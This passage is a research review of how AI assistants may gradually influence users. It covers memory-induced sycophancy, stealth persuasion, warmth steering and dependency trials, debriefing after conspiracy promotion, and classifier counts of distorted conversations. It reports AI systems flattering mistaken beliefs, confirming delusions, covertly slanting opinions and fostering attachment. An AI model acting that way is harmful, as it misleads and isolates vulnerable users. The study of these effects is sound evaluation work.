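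Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes per moral question, about 47 tokens (a few dozen words), yet these notes had far more effect than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues think this is mainly because the notes included the user's mistake but left out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake. A system like this might store "finds visits tiring" and omit the assistant's reply that one exhausting weekend is no reason to stop seeing a sister.

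Memory influenced models to a similar degree when the user was right. On the moral dilemmas, accurate notes led models to switch from a wrong first answer to the correct one 72% to 87% of the time.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used the most careful controls. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person, and counted agreement as a fault only when the message called for correction or resistance. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

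Another person's profile made little difference, and 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions slightly lowered the rate. When those questions came between the user's own profile and the message, the profile's effect shrank to 3.87 points. A reviewer therefore needs to put the profile where the real product puts it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and say it doesn't estimate how often this happens to real users.

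In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median sycophancy failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models with memory. They consider their sycophancy scenarios close to real deployment risk, which is hard to accept because they used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. They also counted a sample as failed if any one of three replies was sycophantic, so a model with a 97.8% failure rate could be failing on as few as 72% of its individual replies. Switching memory off reduced failures substantially, so the memories seem to cause much of the problem in these selected cases.

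Pulipaka and colleagues also tried filtering out memories that weren't closely related to the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

In several of these comparisons, a short description of the user swayed models more than a long conversation did, so reviewers who imitate memory by pasting in old transcripts would probably underestimate its effect. The experiments gave each model a finished history or profile instead of one that grew over time. They are good evidence that memory can raise sycophancy, but they don't show whether sycophancy keeps rising from week to week.

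### Whether memory changes how much a user believes

Memory might also affect the user directly, by making the same words more convincing. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, propose that people treat an assistant's statements as testimony and give them a weight, called "precision", against what they already believe. Memory depth, persona, interpersonal stance and personalization are among the "dials" that might raise that weight by making the assistant seem more reliable.

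As a simple example, suppose a user's agreement with a statement is 30 on a 0–100 scale, and the assistant's reply supports a rating of 70. If her existing belief has a weight of 9 and the reply has a weight of 1, she moves a tenth of the way, or 4 points. If memory doubles the reply's weight, the same reply moves her about 7.3 points.

The paired tests above can't detect this because they measure only what the model writes. A direct test would show people identical replies and vary only whether the assistant appeared to remember the user. In one trial that followed users for weeks, memory made no difference to how they rated the AI, though such ratings may not reflect how much weight people give its claims.

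Morrin and colleagues also caution that heavier chatbot use may be a result of a developing delusion rather than its cause. They report that relatives or coworkers are often the first to notice gradual drift, and that a short break from the chatbot sometimes weakens a conviction. With the lonely man's permission, a reviewer could ask his sister what she had noticed and record what happened during any week he spent without the assistant.

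### Histories too long to read

The 19 people whose logs Jared Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each, in about 250 conversations. A few heavy users account for much of that average, but reading a history of that length would take about 114 hours at 20 seconds a message. Reviewers can instead have a language model summarize it in layers. The first layer is a record of each conversation, the second combines the records for each week, and the third is a timeline of the whole history. The reviewer starts with the timeline and traces any claim that matters back to the original messages.

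Prose summaries can hide a slow change, as with the flu shot conversation. Having the model fill in the same form for every conversation works better. The form records the number of invitations to return, the number of suggestions to see other people, any correction by the assistant, and the message numbers that support each entry. The upper layers can then plot the counts.

People also have to compare a random sample of the records with the original text. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 of 250 conversations, which would take roughly 27 hours, and finds no serious omission. At 95% confidence, as many as 10 of the 250 records could still have one. A reviewer who sampled only the conversations that the summarizer flagged would learn nothing about what it missed.

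A summarizer may also share the blind spots of the assistant under review, especially if both are the same model. A model that writes warm invitations to stay and talk may not report them when it summarizes. A summarizer that dropped corrections, as the memory systems in *Recalling Too Well* did, would make it look as if the assistant had never challenged the user. A second summarizer helps only if it misses different passages. If each independently misses 20% of the important passages, both miss 4%, but if they miss the same passages, both still miss 20%. Developers can check for this with planted patterns, as they would when testing human reviewers.

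### Privacy and donated transcripts

Using another company's model as the summarizer reduces the risk of shared blind spots, but sends someone's private history to that company. Running a different model inside a secure research system avoids this, though that model may be weaker. The conversations also contain details about people who never agreed to a review, such as the man's sister and his colleague. Reviewers can replace names with consistent labels, so that "Person A" is the same person in all twenty sessions.

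Jain and colleagues told participants that their individual queries would remain confidential and let them delete any exchange from the study. Only 6 of the 38 did so, removing 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. This suggests that a study can allow deletion without losing much data. But these students knew from the start that researchers would see their questions, so they could keep sensitive ones to themselves. Someone donating an old history didn't have that chance and might want to delete much more.

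In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite patients to donate transcripts, ideally linked to health records that could show later hospital admissions, self-harm or changes in medication. They recommend using as little data as possible, storing identifying details separately and strictly limiting access.

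Donors will differ from other users. Jain and colleagues invited 80 of the more than 500 people who completed their study's screening survey, and 50 consented. People who feel harmed may be especially willing to donate, while those still attached to an assistant may see no reason to. When donors delete passages, the reviewer should record the date and length of each gap, because several deletions close together could hide the weeks when the pattern began.

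## Following users for weeks in controlled studies

A donated history can show that someone called his friends less as the months passed, but not what he would have done without the assistant. A controlled study provides the missing comparison by giving similar people different assistants, or none, and measuring everyone the same way over the same weeks. The researchers' choices before the first session, especially which groups to compare and how many people to recruit, determine what the study can show.

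### Choosing the comparison groups

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which assistant. If people choose for themselves, those who pick a companion chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't, so any later difference in loneliness could have been there from the start.

Matching groups on known traits is a weaker substitute. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed two groups for five weeks. One group used an assigned AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, and the other used AI as usual. The researchers balanced the groups on traits such as gender identity and tendency to use AI, then compared how much each group changed:

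effect = change in the active group − change in the usual-use group

If attachment to the AI rose by 12 points in the active group and 4 in the other, the estimated effect would be 8 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a news story about chatbots. It can't correct for groups that were already changing at different rates, which is much less likely when a study randomly assigns a large number of people. The study also expresses attachment as a percentage change from the start. That can mislead, because moving from 1 to 2 on a seven-point scale is a 100% rise, while moving from 5 to 6 is a 20% rise.

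Researchers can measure the effect of having an assistant at all by comparing its users with a group that uses no AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had the comparison group play word games for ten minutes a day, the same amount of time the others spent chatting. To study manipulation, researchers also need a neutral-AI group, which talks to the same assistant about the same topics for the same length of time, but without the suspected influence.

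In a hypothetical trial with people like the lonely man, weekly calls to friends fall over a month by 0.2 among those with no assistant, 0.4 among those with a neutral one, and 1.0 among those whose assistant keeps inviting them to stay in. Time spent with an assistant would then account for 0.2 of the last group's drop, and the invitations for 0.6. Without the neutral group, researchers would wrongly attribute the full 0.8 difference to the invitations.

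Measuring the effect of repetition requires a separate comparison. Researchers can give one group a single exposure and measure it again a month later, but that group also spends less time with an AI. A better-controlled design would give people one session with the inviting assistant, then neutral sessions for the rest of the month. If their calls fell by 0.9, most of the effect would have come from the first session.

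### When to measure, and who is left

Researchers should take the baseline measurement well before the influence starts, so that people are less likely to remember their first answers and repeat them for consistency. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes a 1,097-person experiment on biased writing suggestions in which researchers asked for opinions weeks before the writing task.

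Measuring every week shows whether an effect grows, levels off or appears only at the end. Measuring again after use stops shows how much of the effect remains. The month-long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured this for a single conversation, but people may recover differently after a month of conversations. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that some effects of manipulative replies persisted a week later and that repeated exposure was associated with lower recovery. If this holds up, people retain more of the effect the more often they are exposed, and estimates based on one conversation put the eventual plateau too low. A trial that randomly varies the number of exposures is needed to test whether repeated exposure causes the lower recovery.

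Follow-ups can also measure what people do. Guingrich and Graziano planned to check, four weeks after their study ended, whether the chatbot group kept using the chatbot more than the word-game group kept playing the games.

Dropout matters most when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a warm assistant has no effect on attachment, which averages 40 points in both groups, but the tenth of its users who like it least quit. If those people averaged 20 points, the rest average 42.2, and the researchers would see an effect of 2.2 points that doesn't exist. They should therefore report how many people left each group and compare the leavers' baseline answers. Better still, they can keep surveying people who stop using the assistant.

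### How small an effect a study can detect

Researchers should work out before recruiting what size of effect their study could reliably find. For two groups of equal size, the smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, is about

(1.96 + 0.84) · √(2 / n) · √(1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and ρ is the correlation between a person's baseline and final answers. The constants correspond to a 5% false alarm rate, counting effects in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The last factor applies only if the analysis adjusts for the baseline, which removes much of the variation between people.

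With 1,000 people per group and no adjustment, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.0447, or about 0.125 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.8, the last factor is 0.6, and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.075 standard deviations. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects are 3.1 and 1.9 points.

| People per group | No baseline adjustment | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
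|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.418 | 0.362 | 0.251 |
| 250 | 0.251 | 0.217 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 5,000 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

Surveying people every week and averaging their answers also reduces noise. With four weekly surveys that all correlate at 0.8 with one another and with the baseline, 1,000 people per group would be enough to detect an average effect of about 0.057. But if the effect grows steadily from nothing, its average over the month is only 62.5% of its final size, so the final effect would have to reach about 0.092 to be detected this way. A single survey at the end could detect a final effect of 0.075. Averaging therefore suits an effect that appears at once and stays constant, while a study of accumulation should concentrate on the last weeks or on the slope.

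### Debriefing people who were misled

Researchers who deliberately mislead people owe them a correction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a correction works. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it.

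The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and had 1,092 participants. A conversation in favour of the theory raised belief by an average of 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of it rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction, again ending below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

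A general warning may do much less. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes the research on biased writing suggestions, in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Telling participants about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. The two projects differ too much for a firm comparison, but a debriefing that answers the particular claims each participant heard seems safer.

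The encouraging result from Costello and colleagues should be read with caution. The correction came in the same session, so it doesn't show whether belief would have risen again a month later, or whether a correction would work on a belief someone had held for two months. Conversations against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points in people the model hadn't misled, which suggests that the debriefing was itself partly persuasion. People who have just learned that they were deceived may also report less belief than they feel. Conversations promoting one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that hadn't been discussed, so a debriefing study should check those beliefs too.

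The lonely man's case would be harder, because his assistant told him nothing false. A debriefing could show him that the assistant's invitations to come back had more than doubled while its suggestions to ring a friend had fallen by more than half. But this might not send him back to his friends, even if a rebuttal can change a rating.

Debriefing also conflicts with follow-up, because researchers who want to know whether a harmful belief lasts a month have to leave people with it for a month. They can avoid this conflict by studying influence that does little harm, such as swaying which free book someone picks. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used book choices and let participants revise them after the debriefing. A revised choice is better evidence that a correction worked than a lower survey rating.

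### A month with warmer and colder versions of an AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of repeated use so far. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one session and returned about a month later.

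The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. The researchers made it more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the model. A written instruction would have been simpler, but users can override one. When simulated users asked for a different style, the strongly steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that had only written instructions dropped by 3.9 to 4.5.

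The study also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and to use an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one daily session, 1,820 finished the study, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points. About half of that change came from people finding the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time, and the rest from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. A developer who compared the two in a single session would have greatly overestimated how much more users would like the relationship-seeking model after a month.

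Separation distress, meaning how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, moved the other way. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI and rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, more steeply with the warmer ones. But the rise came from the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access to the AI. It might therefore reflect the approaching end of the study more than attachment that grew steadily over the month. Researchers could distinguish the two by ending a trial on different dates for different people, with little advance notice.

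Perceived understanding, a measure that includes feeling connected to the AI, fell by 1.7 points a week overall and faster with the warmer versions. People were sadder to stop talking to the AI even though they felt less understood by it than they had at first.

The table shows the average effect of relationship-seeking and of memory, in points on 0–100 scales for every outcome except health.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Memory compared with no memory |
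|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | None detected |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 | None detected |
| How helpful it is | None detected | None detected |
| Four attachment measures | +2.5 to +10.3 | Mixed, mostly none detected |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| Emotional health and social health | None detected | None detected |

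Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of relational health but mostly had no effect. Participants did notice the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, those with memory switched on averaged 83.6 and the others 33.0. With memory switched off, participants also rated relationship-seeking models as 13 points more personalized, so warmth may have supplied much of the sense of personalization that memory would otherwise have added.

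This doesn't contradict the experiments in which memory made models more sycophantic, because those measured the models' replies, not users' feelings. Users may still take worse advice from an assistant that remembers them, even if they don't like it any more for doing so.

### What the trial says about repetition and dependence

Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28 on this scale. A study comparing only the warmest and coldest versions would have missed the peak, which is closer to the models people were already using.

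The steering vector also affected sycophancy. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Participants with a warmer AI therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, and the trial doesn't show whether warmth or agreeableness made them attached to it. Adding a version that was warm but willing to disagree would help separate the two effects.

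After a month with relationship-seeking AI, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the relationship-avoiding versions. In the single-session study, the same comparison showed no detectable difference a month later. This suggests that the effect depends on repeated use, but the evidence is weakened because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

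To measure behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so time spent saying goodbye was unpaid. After a month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had spoken to the AI only once. Averaged over the doses, relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones. Some people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and 15.8% of them felt more negative about it afterwards.

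Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the AI and separation distress rose or fell over the month. In 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that for every 23 people who used relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more would show this pattern. If the conversations were also about emotional topics, there would be one more for every 11 people.

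The classification behind these figures uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose distress rose by half a point counts the same as one whose distress rose by forty, although the researchers also checked the size of the trends. Since distress rose almost everywhere in the final week, many people would have had an upward trend whatever they thought of the AI. Comparing the versions is still useful because everyone faced the same final week, but 23% is not an estimate of how many people became clinically dependent.

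Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) or social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These results are more informative than most null results because the intervals exclude all but very small average effects over a month. They provide little evidence about heavier use or isolated people, because ten minutes a weekday is far less than some companion chatbot users spend, and the participants were a cross-section of the population, most of whom were presumably not isolated.

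The trial also included weekly attempts to persuade people about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper, so the results they report cover people's relationships with the AI but not its influence on their moral views or donations.

### Separating assigned conditions from heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

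Their best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy use, so this is a correlation. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still make someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to the chatbot. An experiment could test whether heavier use causes these outcomes by randomly encouraging some people to use the chatbot for longer.

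The results for the assigned conditions look more reliable, because participants were assigned at random. People using either voice were slightly less lonely than those using text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People discussing personal topics were slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topic, but less emotionally dependent.

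However, Fang and colleagues calculated these differences after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, which the condition itself affected. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while people with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. If the engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them lonelier, the adjustment removes part of the harm the voice did. It also compares different kinds of people, because someone who uses the chatbot for six minutes a day is average in the engaging-voice group but unusually keen in the text group. The unadjusted difference between the groups is more useful for deciding whether to offer the voice.

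The differences are also very small for a study of this size. The formula gives a smallest detectable difference of roughly 0.08 points for about 327 people per voice or text group, a baseline correlation near 0.88, and the spread of loneliness scores that Fang and colleagues report. They report p = 0.005 for a difference half that size, which would not usually be significant. One possible explanation to check is that the analysis counted several measurements from the same person as if they came from different people. These results are from March 2025. A retitled version followed in October, and the condition effects are worth checking there before relying on them.

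Two other features of the design limit what the study can show about change. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the small fall in average loneliness during the month might reflect the season, as the researchers point out. They also first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. If dependence forms within days, as some of the perceptions in Kirk and colleagues' trial did, the baseline already included part of the effect.

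### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano's trial included a comparison group, which Fang and colleagues' study lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 found no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships.

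With about 90 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations if it adjusted for baseline answers and these correlated with final answers at 0.8, or 0.42 without using the baseline. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social contact saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. They suggest that this is how companion chatbots affect people's social lives. But the researchers did not assign participants to see Replika as humanlike, so some other trait might explain both answers. The measure of impact also ignored direction, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped a friendship scored the same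 as someone who thought it had greatly harmed one.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Kalla and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people to test whether hidden influence on a belief accumulates, which none of the trials above tested. Stealth persuasion, in which the AI pushed people towards one side of an issue without telling them, moved their policy attitudes by an average of 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the AI argued its case openly moved them by 0.36.

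On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the stealth effect is less than 1 point in two months, compared with 9 points in one conversation. If each group had about 1,000 people and the baseline correlation was 0.8, the 95% confidence interval around the stealth effect would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. On those assumptions, the result is compatible with no effect but hard to reconcile with a shift of more than a few points.

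This counts against the idea that small hidden slants will quickly build into large changes of political opinion. The earlier rough calculation for weekly history summaries would predict nearly 12 points after eight weeks, but it assumes that every exposure moves people as much as the first, which now looks doubtful for ordinary political influence. Continuing for longer probably wouldn't increase the effect much. If half of each push fades within a month, an effect that reached 0.034 after eight equal weekly pushes would level off at about 0.045 if the pushes continued.

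How much more the result shows depends on how often the topic came up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. An average over all participants combines them:

average effect = share of people who receive the message · effect on those people

If everyone discussed the policy with the AI, the effect of the slant is 0.034, which would mean that hidden slants barely work. If only one person in ten did, the effect on them would have been about 0.34, almost as large as that of the overt conversation. That would mean that hidden slants work well but that people rarely ask about the topic.

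Reviewers can compare people who raised the topic with the slanted assistant to people who raised it in the neutral group, as long as the slanted assistant didn't prompt more people to raise it. They should not compare people who raised the topic with everyone else, because those who raised it probably care more about it. A further experiment could randomly vary how often the topic arises.

Single-session studies suggest that covert influence can be effective once people engage with a topic. In the writing experiments that UNN describes, attitudes moved towards whichever side the AI favoured on the death penalty, fracking and other issues. PsyPost quotes one of the researchers as saying that this happened even among people who didn't accept the suggestions. Salvi and colleagues randomly promoted a fifth of the books in their catalogue. Instructing the AI to hide its intent made it less persuasive,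 but 40.7% of people still chose a promoted book, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Choosing a book is a much smaller commitment than changing one's mind about a policy, so the two results don't conflict.

Concealment may also handicap political persuasion in particular, because an AI that has to appear neutral can't make most of the overt arguments that work well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found in experiments with 19,145 people that overt AI arguments outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

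The lonely man's situation is different. His assistant talks about seeing people in almost every session because he brings up his own life, and it advises him on decisions that only he makes. The experiment measured attitudes on one policy topic, so it doesn't show what eight weeks of slanted personal advice would do, or what eight weeks would do to a user who has become attached to the assistant.

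The average also doesn't show whether vulnerable users were affected more than others. An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 3.4% of people moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. Researchers can compare people who were isolated at the start with people who were not, but this takes far larger samples. With 1,000 people in each group, half of them isolated, the effect on isolated people would have to differ from the effect on others by about 0.15 standard deviations to be detectable, twice the smallest detectable overall effect. Recruiting mostly isolated people would be more efficient, but it would expose more at-risk people to a study designed to influence them and require closer monitoring.

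### How the results differ by outcome

The trials give different answers for different outcomes, so a reviewer can't use a null result for one to dismiss concern about another.

| Outcome | Effect in the controlled studies | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations from stealth persuasion | Little movement over eight weeks |
| Attachment | 6 points more separation distress with relationship-seeking AI | Rose for everyone, more steeply with warmer AI |
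| Reliance | 2.7 points from relationship-seeking AI, 8.6 from emotional topics | The gap between emotional and political topics grew |
| Wellbeing | None detected from relationship-seeking AI or from Replika | No detectable change over three to four weeks |

The scales differ, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable. If separation distress has a standard deviation of 30 points, a 6-point effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, or six times the stealth effect on political attitudes. The effect on distress may be larger because people enter a study with settled political views but no feelings about a new AI. The size of the effect doesn't show whether growing attachment amounts to manipulation.

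Reliance and self-disclosure show the clearest accumulation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice or information. People assigned to emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those assigned to political topics after the first week, and 10.1 points higher after the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Because topics were randomly assigned and the gaps widened week by week, this is better evidence of a growing effect than the late jump in separation distress. However, the effect came from the topics people discussed, not from any attempt to steer them.

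By contrast, Fang and colleagues found that discussing personal topics was associated with slightly less emotional dependence. The findings may not actually conflict. The comparison group in their study chose its own topics, which could have included personal ones, and their scale measured distress and a felt need for the chatbot, not whether people used its advice. Adjusting for usage could also have changed the result.

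The two trials agree more closely on wellbeing. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier in one, and discussing emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health in the other, by 0.06 standard deviations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up about as well as people who had spoken to the AI only once. The researchers think a month of emotional conversations may have kept people from a possible benefit rather than harming them directly, but this interpretation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the month-long or the single-session study.

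## Measuring outcomes across many users

Trials that recruit volunteers rarely include more than a few thousand people. A developer can measure far more users, and can therefore detect shifts too small to see in any one of them. Suppose the lonely man rates the statement "Seeing friends is usually worth the effort" from 0 to 100, once in March and once in May. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the two surveys correlate at 0.8, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 16 points for ordinary reasons. His two answers therefore can't show whether the assistant lowered his rating by 1 point. But if 10,000 people have the assistant's memory feature and another 10,000 don't, the difference between the two groups' average changes has a standard error of 0.22 points, so a 1-point effect is easy to detect.

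Large samples also make it easier to find patterns that are severe but rare. If a pattern occurs in 1 of every 1,300 conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 46% chance of never seeing it. In 1.5 million conversations, it should turn up more than a thousand times.

Some aggregate metrics count patterns in transcripts, such as the share of conversations in which the assistant confirms a delusion. Others measure changes in users, such as how often they call their friends. A rise in the transcript count doesn't show that anyone changed, and users can change even when their transcripts contain none of the counted patterns.

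### Counting distortion in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published count of patterns in transcripts. It covers 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these.

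| What the study measured | When it arises | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user systematically relies on the AI to say what is right |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user lets the AI make many decisions in several areas of life |

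The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's position. Even a doctor who behaves impeccably has an opportunity to do harm, because the doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness. Likewise, a conversation with severe action distortion potential might contain only good advice.

Two AI models screened and rated the conversations, and no person read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.

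Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, appearing in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

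Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. A single overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the conversations that matter most to someone like the lonely man.

The most common way the AI distorted reality was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated, as users added new claims each time the AI confirmed the last one. This resembles the loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, though the logs aren't enough to establish that the AI's agreement caused the escalation. Conversations about moral judgements and decisions more often stayed at the same level.

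### How accurate the counts are

The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the 0.076% figure, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. Classifier errors could affect it far more. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with a human labeller's on 50 conversations, deliberately including many that looked severe. The two chose the same level 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is decent agreement, but a test of 50 conversations can't show how often the classifier calls an ordinary conversation severe.

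If it did so in just 1 of every 200 conversations that passed the first filter, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the roughly 1,140 severe cases. The filter also causes errors in the other direction. In a separate check, it discarded 11.7% of conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe. Reviewers who have estimates of both kinds of error can correct a count:

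true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the whole process catches 80% of severe cases. The true rate would be about 0.05% with those 550 false alarms (0.037% of all conversations) and 0.095% with none. Severe cases would be rare either way, but a reviewer shouldn't treat 0.076% as precise. To narrow the range, people would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, with users' consent.

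Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized distortion", meaning signs within the conversation that the harm had happened. For example, a user might say they had ended a relationship because of a false belief, or regret sending a message that the AI wrote. The classifier found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for action distortion in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. The researchers consider these figures a probable lower bound, because most people who regret a decision don't go back and tell the chatbot. But they checked this classifier on only a handful of examples. The 0.048% amounts to about 720 conversations, out of some 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,200, half of the 720 would be mistakes.

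The study examined each conversation in isolation, which is its main weakness for measuring cumulative manipulation. The classifier's instructions covered the cumulative effect within a conversation, but it had no access to the same person's other conversations. The lonely man's twenty sessions would have counted as twenty separate conversations, probably all rated none or mild.

The study's rates also don't measure how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion occurred in conversations at random, about 1.5% of people with twenty conversations would experience it at least once. If it always affected the same people, only 0.076% would experience it, but in every conversation they had. The second situation would be far more worrying for those people, but the rate per conversation would be the same in both.

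### A rise over time with no known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also increased that summer, then partly declined.

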